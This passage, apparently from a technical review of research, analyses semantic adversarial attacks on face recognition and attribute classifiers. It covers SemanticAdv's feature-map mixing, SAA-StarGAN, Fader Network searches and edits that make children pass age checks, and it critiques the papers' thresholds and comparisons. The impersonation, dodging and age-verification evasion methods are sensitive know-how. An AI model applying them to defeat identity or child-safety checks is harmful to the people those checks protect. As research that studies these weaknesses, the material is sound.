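where $\Phi$ is the distance between the two embeddings and $\kappa$ is a constant that the attacker chooses in advance. While the distance is greater than $\kappa$, the loss equals the distance, and each step brings the picture closer to the target person. Once the distance is below $\kappa$, the loss stays at $\kappa$ whatever the picture does, and its gradient is zero. Only the smoothness penalty still acts on $\beta$. The finished picture therefore tends to end up close to $\kappa$, since going further brings no reward.

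Dodging uses the same search with a change of sign. In *verification_attack.py*, the script that Qiu and colleagues released for face verification, the dodging option makes the threshold negative and replaces the target's photograph with the attacker's own. The search then increases the distance until it exceeds the threshold. The script compares the new picture with the photograph that the attack started from, whereas a real system would usually compare it with a different photograph of the same person, which is already some distance from the original.

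The script also settles what kind of distance $\Phi$ is. The paper calls it a normalised $L_2$ distance, but the code scales both embeddings to length 1 and adds up the squared differences over their 256 numbers, which makes it a squared distance. For two embeddings at an angle $\theta$, that comes to

$$\Phi=2-2\cos\theta,$$

so it is 0 for identical directions and 2 for directions at right angles.

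Qiu and colleagues choose $\kappa$ based on the false positive rate. For their main target, a 101-layer ResNet trained with a softmax loss, they use 1.24, 1.05, 0.60 and 0.30. An attacker must bring the two faces within about 68 degrees of each other at 1.24, 45 degrees at 0.60 and 32 degrees at 0.30.

Qiu and colleagues also attacked a 50-layer ResNet, and trained both sizes with a second loss, the cosine loss, as well. Each network needs its own distance for a given false positive rate:

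| False positive rate | ResNet-50, softmax | ResNet-101, softmax | ResNet-50, cosine | ResNet-101, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.181 | 1.244 | 1.447 | 1.469 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 1.058 | 1.048 | 1.293 | 1.242 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.657 | 0.597 | 0.864 | 0.809 |

At a distance threshold of about 1.24, the softmax version of ResNet-101 wrongly matches 10 in 10,000 pairs of different people, and the cosine version wrongly matches 3 in 10,000. Comparisons between networks therefore have to use the same false acceptance rate and let the distance threshold differ.

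### Generation threshold and test threshold

The attacker's $\kappa$ is the generation threshold, and the system under attack applies its own test threshold. The released script has a separate setting for each and sets them equal if the user specifies only one. Qiu and colleagues label the thresholds by their false positive rates, as "G-FPR" and "T-FPR".

A picture made with a generation threshold of 1.24 usually ends up just below it and fails at a test threshold of 0.60. That failure is little evidence about whether the attack could have reached 0.60, because the search stopped at 1.24. A picture made with a generation threshold of 0.60 has a wide margin when the test threshold is 1.24. The main use of a low generation threshold is that, with this margin, another network may also accept the picture, even though it will place it at a somewhat different distance from the target.

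Qiu and colleagues use the $\kappa$ setting of 0.30 only as a target for the attacker, when making pictures for commercial services whose embeddings they could not inspect. They give its false positive rate as below one in 10,000, without an exact figure. Hardly anyone would run a system at 0.30. Moving the ResNet-101 softmax model from 1.24 to 0.60 already lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs from 98.8% to 92.8%, and 0.30 would reject still more genuine users. A lower $\kappa$ also makes the edits more visible, since the search has to alter more of the face, and Qiu and colleagues chose pictures made at 0.30 for one of their illustrations for this reason.

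Adam runs for up to 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 when the target threshold is 0.30, and for up to 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 for the looser thresholds.

### The smoothness penalty

With hundreds of thousands of free values, the search could set neighbouring entries of $\beta$ to 0 and 1 in a speckled pattern that fools the network and looks like noise. The penalty discourages this by comparing each position in the grid with the one below it and the one to its right:

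$$L_{smooth}=\sum_{h,w}\|\beta_{h+1,w}-\beta_{h,w}\|_2^2+\sum_{h,w}\|\beta_{h,w+1}-\beta_{h,w}\|_2^2.$$

$\beta_{h,w}$ is the list of 512 mixing numbers at row $h$ and column $w$, one for each channel. Each sum covers the positions that have such a neighbour. The script's default weight $\lambda$ is 0.01.

Because the penalty squares the differences in $\beta$, it favours gradual ramps over sharp jumps. If $\beta$ has to rise from 0 to 1 across the face, a single jump adds 1 to the penalty, while ten steps of 0.1 add only $10\times0.01=0.1$. Gradual ramps probably suit a face, where a hard edge in the middle of a cheek would show. Qiu and colleagues say that the penalty encourages patches of constant value, but that better describes a penalty on the unsquared differences.

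The penalty also leaves the attacker more freedom than its name suggests. It compares positions within a channel, not across channels, so at any one position the first channel can come from the edited face and the second from the original. The penalty also doesn't depend on which end of its range $\beta$ is near. Even if $\lambda$ were large enough to force $\beta$ to be constant across each channel's grid, the attacker could still choose 512 different numbers, one per channel.

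### Correcting StarGAN's reconstruction

StarGAN does not return a photograph unchanged, even with the photograph's own attributes. Without a correction, the picture at $\beta=1$ would already differ from the original before the attack had done anything. So before mixing, Qiu and colleagues look for a substitute input whose reconstruction resembles the real photograph as closely as possible:

$$x'=\arg\min_{x'}\|G(x',c)-x\|.$$

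Both sets of feature maps are then computed from $x'$ instead of $x$, to compensate for the generator's distortion. If the generator made every pixel 10% darker, a pixel with brightness 100 would come out at 90, so the substitute would start at about 111 to come out at 100.

The released code differs slightly from the formula in that it takes 300 Adam steps and adds a second, equally weighted term that keeps $x'$ close to $x$. In the darkening example, the best compromise is an input of about 105, which comes out at 94.5, so the correction removes a little under half of the error. The extra term probably keeps the substitute looking like a face, which matters because the second run of the encoder has to edit it.

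This step optimises pixels directly, but it uses no information about the target person. To check whether it contributes to the attack's success, Qiu and colleagues tested the substitute $x'$, its reconstruction and its plain attribute edits against all four networks. At the loosest threshold, the networks accepted the plain edits as the target person for at most 0.31% of faces, even when any one of the 17 edits could count as a success. At the two stricter thresholds, they accepted none. The search over $\beta$ therefore accounts for practically all of the attack's success.

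### Other targets

Only the adversarial loss is specific to face verification. To attack a network that locates facial landmarks, Qiu and colleagues replaced the embedding distance with Houdini, a loss designed for networks whose output has many parts, and ran the search for up to 2,000 steps. In one task, they tried to make the network output eye landmarks rotated by 90 degrees.

The attack also fooled a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. In this version, a map of the scene's layout replaces the attribute vector, and the edit inserts an object, such as a car beside a pedestrian. Mixing the maps for the scenes with and without the new car produced an image in which the network failed to detect the pedestrian.

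### Ranking the attributes first: SAA-StarGAN

SemanticAdv does not specify which attribute to change. Qiu and colleagues ran it 17 times for each pair of people, once per attribute. Khedr, Xiong and He (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes*, object that earlier attacks choose an attribute without regard to the particular face. A fringe might strongly affect how a network represents one person but hardly affect how it represents another. Their attack, SAA-StarGAN, ranks the attributes for each photograph and edits only the top one or two.

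One of their two rankings uses cosine similarity. The attacker edits the photograph once for each attribute, computes an embedding for every edited version, and compares it with the embedding of the original:

$$s_j=\cos\bigl(\phi(x),\,\phi(G(x,c^{(j)}))\bigr),$$

where $\phi$ is the verification network and $c^{(j)}$ is the attribute vector with attribute $j$ changed. A low $s_j$ means that the edit moved the embedding a long way. If glasses give 0.70, bangs 0.85 and pale skin 0.95, the attacker picks glasses, or glasses and bangs together. For embeddings of length 1, ranking by cosine and ranking by distance give the same order.

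For the other ranking, Khedr and colleagues train a face-verification model to predict attributes and rank them by the probabilities it returns. These probabilities measure how strongly an attribute appears in the photograph, but an obvious attribute can have little influence on the embedding.

The distance an edit moves the embedding is the natural criterion for dodging but not for impersonation, since a large move can lead away from the target. The edits that move the embedding furthest may also be the most likely to make a human see a different person.

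### Blending with attention weights

After the edit, SAA-StarGAN blends features too, but it takes them from two layers of the generator and leaves the mixing weights to an attention module. The module comes from Dai, Gieseke and colleagues (2020), in *Attentional Feature Fusion*, who built it for image classifiers and had no attack in mind. Classifiers often merge the outputs of two layers by adding them, which gives each layer the same weight whatever the image contains. For two feature maps $X$ and $Y$ of the same shape, Dai and colleagues compute instead

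$$Z=M(X+Y)\odot X+\bigl(1-M(X+Y)\bigr)\odot Y,$$

where $M$ is a small network that returns a weight between 0 and 1 for every entry.

$M$ has two branches. The local branch combines the values of all the channels at each position separately. The global branch first averages each grid to a single number, which keeps information about the image's overall content but discards where things are. The module adds the two results and applies a sigmoid function to map the sum to between 0 and 1. If the branches return 0.4 and 1.0 for some entry, the sum of 1.4 becomes a weight of 0.80, and values of 3 in $X$ and 1 in $Y$ blend to 2.6.

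This formula has nearly the same form as SemanticAdv's, with $M$ in place of $\beta$, but the weights are obtained differently. The attacker solves for $\beta$ afresh for each face and each target, and every entry can take whatever value lowers the loss. The attention weights are computed from the features, so two positions with identical features always receive identical weights, while $\beta$ could be 0 at one and 1 at the other. SemanticAdv also mixes one layer's output under two attribute settings, whereas the attention blend mixes the outputs of two layers.

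SAA-StarGAN also has a version for an attacker who sees only the scores that the target model returns and cannot compute gradients through it. This version drops the attention module and goes back to mixing the maps for the original and the changed attributes, with a single number for all the entries:

| Attack | What it mixes | Mixing weights |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | One layer's maps, for original and changed attributes | One per entry, found by gradient search |
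| SAA-StarGAN with attention | Maps from two layers | One per entry, computed from the features |
| SAA-StarGAN, score-only | Maps for original and changed attributes | One number for all entries |

In the two-entry example, the score-only attacker is again limited to the line between (1, 4) and (3, 0). The attacker has a single number to tune, which is easy to do by trial and error without gradients. The images along this line differ from those produced by mixing attribute values, because the encoder is nonlinear and a half-strength attribute does not give the halfway feature map. The attacker can choose only how much of the edit to apply, so success depends heavily on the choice of attribute.

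Unlike SemanticAdv, *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Perez, 2023) deliberately restricts the search. It changes StyleGAN latent codes only along combinations of attribute directions, with a separate limit on how far each attribute may move. The limits are meant to preserve the person's identity, and they rule out the kind of off-attribute mixture that SemanticAdv depends on. The restricted search still finds adversarial faces, including a slightly altered picture of a woman that closely resembles her but that a face-recognition model matches to a different woman.

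## Full-access experiments on attribute classifiers

With full access to a gender classifier, Joshi and colleagues changed its prediction on 97 to 99% of faces by searching over three attribute values. Their other versions of the attack succeeded on 30 to 86% of faces. They also compared the search with pixel-bounded attacks, but the pixel bound was probably too loose to limit them.

### The classifier and the measure of success

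The target was a small network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers. Joshi and colleagues trained it on 70% of CelebA and kept 10% for testing. They drew 500 photographs at random from the test set, edited each with every version of the attack, and reported the classifier's accuracy on the edited pictures, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

The paper reports that the classifier is 99.7% accurate on unedited photographs, but the supplement to *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* reports 95.6%. The lower figure is more plausible, because human annotators in Wu and colleagues' audit agreed about "male" less than 99.7% of the time.

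The discrepancy may not matter much, because the accuracies after an attack probably do not refer to the CelebA labels. In one test, an age classifier was still 93% accurate on the worst of ten random edits per face, while Liu and colleagues' classifier was 87% accurate on unedited photographs. Joshi and colleagues may have counted an answer as correct if it matched the classifier's original answer, or attacked only faces that the classifier first got right. In either case, the attack success rate is 100% minus the accuracy.

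### Results against the gender classifier

| Editor | Attributes the attacker could change | Accuracy after gradient search | Accuracy after ten random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Fader Network | Eyeglasses | 52% | 89% |
| Single Fader Network | Age | 35% | 96% |
| Single Fader Network | Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Multi-attribute Fader Network | Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3% | 89% |
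| Multi-attribute Fader Network | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 81% |
| Multi-attribute Fader Network | Eyeglasses, age, smiling | 3% | 87% |
| Cascade of Fader Networks | Eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18% | 55.6% |
| Cascade of Fader Networks | Age, nose shape, eye shape | 20% | 93% |
| AttGAN | Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

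Changing nose shape was by far the most effective single-attribute attack, although annotators agree least about this attribute. The slider may well change more than the nose. For example, if annotators applied "pointy nose" more often to women, a Fader Network trained on their labels could have learned to change other features that distinguish women from men in the photographs.

The multi-attribute networks left at most 15 of the 500 faces correctly classified. Joshi and colleagues credit the additional attributes, but these networks were also deeper and wider than the single-attribute ones. The cascades come closer to isolating the effect of the number of attributes, because they reuse the single-attribute networks. With the cascade of eyeglasses, age and nose shape, the classifier's accuracy was 18%, slightly higher than with the nose-shape network alone. An attacker could have left the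 first two sliders at their original values and moved only the third, so a good search should have done about as well as the nose-shape network. Either the search missed settings that work, or the extra reconstructions made the nose edit less effective.

The AttGAN results give clearer evidence that the search missed some settings that fool the classifier. With five attributes, gradient search fooled the classifier on 148 faces, while ten random settings fooled it on 336. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness (2019)*, a checklist for experiments of this kind, treats such a result as a sign that the attack can be improved. The classifier's 70.4% accuracy under gradient search therefore reflects how well this search worked, and a good attack with the same five sliders would reduce it to 32.8% or lower.

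This also undermines Joshi and colleagues' explanation for the difference between the two AttGAN versions, which attributes the fall from 70.4% to 39.4% to the eyebrow slider. An attacker with six sliders can always leave the eyebrow slider unchanged, so a good search with six would also reach 32.8% or lower. Random guessing became less successful when the eyebrows were added. The gradient search may have improved because the sixth slider helped it avoid places where it had been getting stuck, or because the first run was poor.

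The AttGAN figures also don't show whether the generator's errors alone confuse the classifier. The random test counts a face as correct only if the classifier is right on all ten of its edits, so with an accuracy of 32.8%, the classifier could be right on anywhere from 33% to 93% of individual edits.

### The age classifier

Against an age classifier with the same architecture, the attacks were weaker but followed a similar pattern. Single Fader Networks reduced accuracy to 70% with eyeglasses, 61% with gender and 48% with nose shape. Multi-attribute networks reduced it to 12% with eyeglasses, chubbiness and pale skin; 7% with gender, chubbiness and pale skin; and 28% with eyeglasses, gender and smiling. Three cascades reduced it to between 30% and 42%. With ten random settings, accuracy stayed at or above 68%. Joshi and colleagues did not report an AttGAN version of this experiment.

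The attacker had no age slider in this experiment and had to change the age classifier's prediction by editing other attributes. With an age slider, the age classifier might have been expected to be the easier target, since people often disagree about who looks young.

### The comparison with pixel attacks

Joshi and colleagues ran four other attacks against the gender classifier:

| Attack | Accuracy after the attack |
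|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, maximum-norm version | 0% |
| Best multi-attribute search | 1% |
| Best single-attribute search | 14% |
| PGD | 26.2% |
| Rotation and shifting | 41% |
| FGSM | 91.6% |

They conclude that attribute search outperforms FGSM and PGD and is comparable to Carlini-Wagner. The table includes only the best version of each kind of attribute search. Four of the ten versions were weaker than PGD: both AttGAN versions and the single networks for eyeglasses and age.

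The larger problem is the limit on pixel change. To make the comparison fair, Joshi and colleagues gave the pixel attacks a limit of 1.74, the largest pixel change that their multi-attribute attacks had made. They do not give units, but they write in the supplement that they scaled the images to values between −1 and 1. If 1.74 is on that scale, it covers 87% of the distance from black to white, or about 222 of 255 brightness levels. A limit of 8 levels would be 0.063 on the same scale.

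Such a limit allows almost any change to a photograph. Changing each pixel by up to 1, which is half the pixel range on this scale, is already enough to turn all 500 photographs into the same grey rectangle. The classifier assigns that rectangle one label, which is wrong for either all the men or all the women. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* uses this argument to show that no classifier can beat guessing once the bound reaches half the pixel range.

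At a limit of 1.74, the attacker can do more than turn a photograph grey. A white pixel can fall from 1 to −0.74 and a black one can rise from −1 to 0.74, so every pixel can reach any value between −0.74 and 0.74. Multiplying all the values in a photograph of a man by 0.74 gives a picture with slightly less contrast that still shows a man. The attacker can turn any photograph of a woman into that picture without exceeding the limit. A competent attack should therefore bring accuracy to about zero, as Carlini-Wagner did.

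PGD left 131 faces correctly classified, so on this reading it failed for some reason other than the bound. It may have had too few steps or a badly chosen step size. The FGSM figure is even stranger, because a single step of 1.74, clipped to the valid range, pushes every value it changes to within 0.26 of black or white. It is hard to see how a classifier could recognise gender in 91.6% of such pictures. The classifier may have been so confident that the gradient of its training loss rounded to zero, in which case FGSM would have left many pixels unchanged. The Carlini-Wagner loss largely avoids this problem by comparing scores directly. Joshi and colleagues' attribute search also uses a version of that loss, so it had an advantage over PGD and FGSM unrelated to attributes.

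All of this depends on inferring the scale of the 1.74 bound. The bound is supposed to be the largest change made by the attribute edits, and changing every pixel by less than 2 levels out of 255 can't add a visible pair of glasses, so 1.74 does not seem to be measured in those levels. If it were, the bound would be very strict and the PGD and FGSM results would look more ordinary.

The PGD and FGSM figures therefore show only that attribute search beat two weak runs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also notes that FGSM was never meant to be a strong test. Carlini-Wagner is the more useful comparison, and it beat the best attribute search by five faces in 500. Later in their paper, Joshi and colleagues observe that attribute attacks are less effective than pixel attacks when both use the same loss.

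Engstrom and colleagues' rotation and shifting attack is more like attribute search in one respect, because it also has only a few controls. It tries a grid of settings and needs no gradients. Its 59% success rate is well below that of the multi-attribute Fader Networks. However, slightly rotating a photograph does not change the person's gender, so every success is a mistake by the classifier.

### Pixel attacks designed for attributes

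In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016), Rozsa, Günther and colleagues had already attacked CelebA classifiers by changing pixels. They trained a separate network for each of the forty attributes, with a positive score meaning "present" and a negative one "absent". Their method, the fast flipping attribute attack, follows the gradient that moves the score towards zero. It doubles the step until the classification flips, then searches backwards for the smallest change that still flips it. Unlike FGSM, it makes larger changes to pixels that have more influence on the score.

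*Facial Attributes* (Rozsa, Günther and colleagues, 2018) extends the method to a single network that predicts all forty attributes. Suppose the network's scores are 0.8 for eyeglasses, −0.6 for moustache and 0.9 for young. To flip "moustache" while discouraging changes to the other answers, the attacker aims for scores of 0.8, 0 and 0.9. The paper also adds an iterative version that recomputes the gradient after each small step.

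They tested these attacks on 1,000 CelebA photographs and counted a success only if the new picture scored at least 0.95 on a measure of structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. On attributes that the classifiers had first predicted correctly, the success rates were:

| Attack | One gradient | Recomputed gradients |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, separate networks | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| Fast flipping attribute, separate networks | 36.6% | 59.7% |
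| Fast flipping attribute, joint network | 44.0% | 73.8% |

These rates average over forty attributes and come from larger networks than the one Joshi and colleagues attacked, so the gap between 73.8% and 99% does not show that attribute edits are stronger. Rozsa and colleagues also required the change to be nearly invisible.

Success varied widely between attributes. On the separate networks, the attacks could flip the answer for most photographs on "young" and "big nose", but for none on "wavy hair" or "wearing necklace". Rozsa and colleagues take this as evidence that some attribute networks are robust. The evidence is weak, because a working attack with no limit on the change should flip every answer, and their iterative attack flipped only 65.7% on the separate networks even without the similarity requirement. Retraining the networks with a softmax loss raised the success rate of iterative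 FGSM without the requirement from 56.6% to 88.5%, so much of the apparent robustness came from how the networks were trained.

The joint network had also learned to link related attributes. More than 70% of the pictures that flipped its prediction for "goatee", "moustache" or "sideburns" also flipped "no beard", even though the attack was designed to leave the other scores unchanged.

### When the edit may change the right answer

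The pixel changes in Rozsa and colleagues' experiments were too small to alter what a viewer sees, so the correct answer stayed the same. Attribute edits are less certain to preserve it, and the moustache slider in AttGAN is the clearest problem. An attack might add a moustache to a photograph of a woman and lead the classifier to answer "male". That answer is wrong if the classifier is supposed to give the gender of the person photographed, but it may well be right if the classifier is supposed to give what a viewer would say about the edited picture.

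The first definition is convenient but too broad, since it would count a complete transformation of a woman's face into a man's as a successful attack. The second requires asking viewers. Joshi and colleagues mention that Song and colleagues used crowd workers to check the gender of artificially generated faces, but report no such check of their own edits.

*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks (2025)* describes a search through the latent space of StyleGAN3 for changes that alter the outputs of CelebA classifiers. Facial hair was among the features that pushed the gender classifier towards "male". This is reasonable evidence for a classifier to use, so an attack that adds a moustache may be changing a feature that should affect the output.

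The moustache objection applies only to the AttGAN versions, which were among the weakest. The multi-attribute Fader Networks used eyeglasses, age, chubbiness, pale skin and smiling, none of which should change a person's gender. Age is the most doubtful of these, because its slider affects the whole face and the search could push it well beyond its training values. Editing a woman's picture to change her age may also make her look more masculine. Results broken down by original gender would help, since adding a moustache can make a woman look male, but removing one does not make a man look female.

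### Generated edits against newer age estimators

Age verification avoids this ambiguity, because the system is supposed to estimate the person's true age and a false beard does not make anyone older. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, tested seven age estimators on photographs of children. The estimators included specialised vision models and general-purpose models that answer questions about images. The researchers drew beard stubble, moustaches, eye makeup and lipstick onto the faces with simple graphics, then made more realistic versions with the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. They counted how often an estimator that had correctly placed a child under 13 now answered 13 or over:

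| Edit | Simple drawing | Generated image |
|---|---|---|
| Beard | 20.8% | 36.3% |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 15.7% |
| Eye makeup | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 8.8% |

Generated beards raised the estimated age by 6.5 years on average, compared with 2.9 for drawn ones. The effect varied widely between models. On one set of photographs, drawn stubble fooled MiVOLO, a specialised age estimator, on 61.4% of the children it had first classified correctly, but fooled LLaVA-1.6, a general-purpose model, on 1.4%.

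Sarridis and colleagues chose the edits in advance and used no gradients, so their rates do not measure how well a full-access attack would do. Some edits worked against the attacker, such as drawn eye makeup, which lowered one model's age estimates by up to 1.8 years on average. A search like Joshi and colleagues' could adjust each edit's strength for each face and would drop edits that made a child look younger, so it would probably succeed more often.

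## Full-access experiments on face verification

With full access to a face-verification network, the Carlini-Wagner attack made it accept every face as a chosen other person. At a strict threshold, SemanticAdv matched that only when the attacker could try seventeen attributes and keep the best result.

### The test

Qiu and colleagues drew 1,280 people at random from CelebA and paired each with someone else to impersonate. Each search for an adversarial picture changed one attribute, adding it if the face lacked it and removing it otherwise. They ran 17 searches per pair, so each combination of network and threshold required 21,760 adversarial pictures.

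The four target ResNets were much stronger than the small gender classifier that Joshi and colleagues attacked. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of photographs for testing face verification, they classified between 99.3% and 99.7% of pairs correctly.

In the full-access tests, the generation and test thresholds were the same, so an attack succeeded if it reached its target distance. For comparison, Qiu and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack once per pair, for up to 1,000 steps, with a penalty on pixel changes.

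### Attribute values against feature maps

Mixing the old and new attribute values with a single number succeeded on one face in 1,280 (0.08%) for the ResNet-101 trained with a softmax loss. The rate was 0.16% on both ResNet-50 models and 0.31%, or four faces, on the ResNet-101 trained with a cosine loss. These figures are for the loosest threshold, at which the models wrongly accept one in 1,000 pairs of strangers.

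Mixing feature maps succeeded on 99% or more of faces at that threshold, whichever layer of StarGAN the attacker chose. The choice of layer mattered at the stricter threshold of one in 10,000. On the ResNet-101 with softmax loss, the success rates were:

| What the attacker mixes | Mixing numbers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute values | 1 | 0.08% | 0% |
| First maps after the last shrinking step | 401,408 | 99.38% | 59.53% |
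| Second maps after the last shrinking step | 401,408 | 100% | 98.44% |
| Last maps before enlargement | 401,408 | 100% | 99.45% |
| Maps after the first enlargement | 802,816 | 100% | 97.58% |
| Maps after the second enlargement | 1,605,632 | 99.69% | 73.52% |

Qiu and colleagues conjecture that feature maps work better because they give the attacker more freedom. This is surely part of the reason, but the number of mixing values isn't the only factor. The attack failed on 40% of faces with the first maps after shrinking and on under 1% with the last maps before enlargement, although both have the same number of values. The maps after the second enlargement have four times as many values but also did worse than the last maps before enlargement.

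For their main attack, Qiu and colleagues chose the last feature maps before upsampling, which they say still carry semantic information. Mixing closer to the output may do little more than blend the two finished images patch by patch. Mixing too early may also fail, because later layers might turn an odd combination of features back into a more ordinary face. The layer comparison cannot confirm either explanation.

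### What the named attribute contributes

Before the search, the 17 plain edits together fooled each network on at most four of the 1,280 faces. An attribute change alone, such as adding glasses, therefore does not explain why a network took the person in a successful picture for someone else.

Even those few successes look like chance. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, a network should accept about 1.3 of 1,280 pairs of strangers without any attack, and here each face had 17 slightly different chances to match. On one network, StarGAN's reconstructions of three faces matched the target person even with no attribute changed.

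The plain edits also have the same rates as mixing attribute values on all four networks. The search over mixtures includes the full edit as one of its settings, so optimising the mixture apparently brought no improvement.

The named change does not deceive the model by itself. An edit such as "add glasses" contains no information about the person to impersonate. Only the search adds that information, so wearing a real pair of glasses would presumably not help an attacker.

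At the loosest threshold, all 17 searches succeeded on 92.0% to 99.8% of faces, depending on the network. The attacker could reach the same target person by changing the hair colour, the mouth or the eyebrows. This also suggests that the meaning of the attribute matters little, because otherwise some of these edits should have led away from the target.

### Counting seventeen attempts

With 17 pictures per face, there are three ways to calculate a success rate:

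- **Best:** a face counts as a success if at least one of the 17 pictures works.
- **Average:** every picture counts separately.
- **Worst:** a face counts only if all 17 pictures work.

If 13 of the 17 pictures of one face work, that face contributes 100% to the best rate, 76% to the average and nothing to the worst. At a false positive rate of one in 10,000, the three methods give very different results:

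| Network | Best | Average | Worst | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 100% | 83.5% | 33.6% | 100% |
| ResNet-101, softmax | 100% | 76.6% | 19.8% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, cosine | 100% | 95.6% | 67.0% | 100% |
| ResNet-101, cosine | 100% | 91.1% | 48.7% | 100% |

The layer comparison also appears to use the best rate, although its 99.45% is seven faces short of the 100% here. The two figures probably come from separate runs.

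Qiu and colleagues compare their best rate with Carlini-Wagner's. They consider this fair because a pixel attack makes only one picture per face, while a choice of attributes is an advantage of their method. This is reasonable for a full-access attacker, who can try all 17 pictures on her own copy of the network and submit only one that works. But the 17 searches, at up to 500 steps each, may take 8,500 steps in total, compared with 1,000 for Carlini-Wagner's single search.

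The average is the fair figure to compare with the Carlini-Wagner pixel attack, because it is the chance that one edited picture works when the attribute is chosen without regard to the face. On the ResNet-101 with softmax loss, the average is 76.6%, against 100% for Carlini-Wagner. The worst rate measures how often an attacker could pick any attribute, perhaps for its looks, and still succeed, a choice that Carlini-Wagner doesn't offer.

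If each picture had an independent 76.6% chance of working, all 17 would work for only about 1% of faces. The actual figure, the worst rate, is 19.8%, so successes cluster. Some pairs of people are easy to attack whatever the attribute, perhaps because their embeddings start closer together, and others are hard with most attributes.

The attack succeeded more often on the cosine networks, which Qiu and colleagues describe as better at recognising faces but more vulnerable. Looser thresholds may be part of the reason. At one false match in 10,000, the cosine version of ResNet-101 accepts two faces if their embeddings are within about 53 degrees of each other, while the limit for the softmax version is 45 degrees.

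### Which attributes worked best

At the loosest threshold, nearly every attribute had a success rate close to 100%. At the one-in-10,000 threshold, "mouth slightly open" and "arched eyebrows" fell below 50%, while "pale skin" and "eyeglasses" fell much less. Qiu and colleagues found that, in general, attributes describing a colour or the whole face, such as hair colour and skin, worked better than those describing a local shape, such as the mouth or earrings. They suggest that the networks had learned to be more robust to differences in local shape than in colour.

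Glasses don't fit this explanation well, since they are a local shape and worked well. The pattern may have more to do with StarGAN. The attacker can use only the feature values that the edit has changed, and making the skin paler probably changes many more of them than raising the eyebrows does. A low success rate for eyebrows might then reflect only how few values the attacker could use, not how well the network handles eyebrows.

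The attack's results on other tasks support this second reading. On street scenes, the segmentation network assigned the attacker's chosen label to 83.8% of pixels. On faces, the landmark network's error relative to the attacker's rotated eye positions fell from 28.0 to 8.6 with glasses and 10.7 with pale skin, but only to 23.4 with arched eyebrows. Landmark networks are built to locate shapes, yet the same attributes worked best and worst as in face verification. That would be a coincidence if the explanation were how verification networks learn colour and shape. A better test would be to compare attributes after scaling their edits to change the feature maps by equal amounts.

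Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, found a similar order with a different generator. They searched over five StyleGAN controls (pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses) and measured how much of each control's permitted range the attack used. Eyeglasses ranked first for all three face-recognition networks, and smile and gender ranked in the last two places. However, they set the ranges by eye, so the ranking depends partly on their judgment of a fair range for each control.

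### Why attribute values fooled gender classifiers

Searching over attribute values succeeded on at most 0.31% of faces in these experiments, but on up to 99% in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*. The results are compatible because the attackers had different goals and controls.

To pass as a chosen target in face verification, an edited image must land in a far smaller region than it would to fool a gender classifier, where it only has to cross a single boundary. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, only about one in 1,000 strangers falls inside that region.

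The attacker in Qiu and colleagues' test could also adjust only one mixing number, between 0 and 1, whereas Joshi and colleagues' most successful searches adjusted three values between −3 and 3.

Pérez and colleagues' experiments help to separate these causes, because they keep the same five controls and vary the goal and the range. They generated 100,000 artificial people with StyleGAN and attacked 5,000 of them. Within a range that they judged would preserve identity, the results were:

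| Network | Matched to anyone else | Matched to one of ten chosen people |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 15.1% | 0.06% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 23.1% | 0.20% |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 29.0% | 0.26% |

The success rates for impersonating chosen people were as low as those Qiu and colleagues found for mixing attribute values, even though this attacker had five controls. The rates were around a hundred times higher when any wrong person would do. Accuracy under attack also fell from around 85% to around 70% as the database grew from 5,000 to a million people, because there were more possible wrong matches.

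The size of the allowed range had an equally large effect. The search for any wrong match succeeded on 2% to 7% of faces with a quarter of the original range, and on 87% to 96% with eight times the original range. The search for chosen people succeeded on all 5,000 faces once it could leave the allowed range, although a human might then also see a different person.

Some of the gap between the goals may come from the algorithms, because Pérez and colleagues used PGD for the open goal and a different algorithm, which looks for the smallest successful change, for the chosen people. Still, these results make it likely that changing several attribute values over a wide range would also have done much better on Qiu and colleagues' pairs, though the faces would have been less believable.

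Qiu and colleagues suggest that the small number of controls may also explain why some of the pictures by Joshi and colleagues are blurry and full of artefacts. The generators are a simpler explanation, since Fader Networks blur faces even without an attack.

### Pixel-bounded attacks and newer editors

Carlini-Wagner does not cap the change to the image, so it cannot settle how attribute edits compare with pixel-bounded attacks. Khedr and colleagues ran both kinds for *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes*. They took 5,000 source and 5,000 target identities from CelebA, and limited PGD and MI-FGSM to 8 brightness levels per pixel and 40 steps. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the full-access impersonation rates were:

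| Attack | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.7% | 100% |
| SemanticAdv | 99.8% | 95.8% |
| Two attributes chosen at random | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| SAA-StarGAN, top attribute | 100% | 99.7% |
| SAA-StarGAN, top two attributes | 100% | 99.1% |

The SAA-StarGAN rows show results with attributes ranked by cosine similarity. Ranking by probability gave nearly the same success rates. For dodging, every attack in the table succeeded at least 99.8% of the time. The dodging tests, as in SemanticAdv, compared each edited image with the original photograph.

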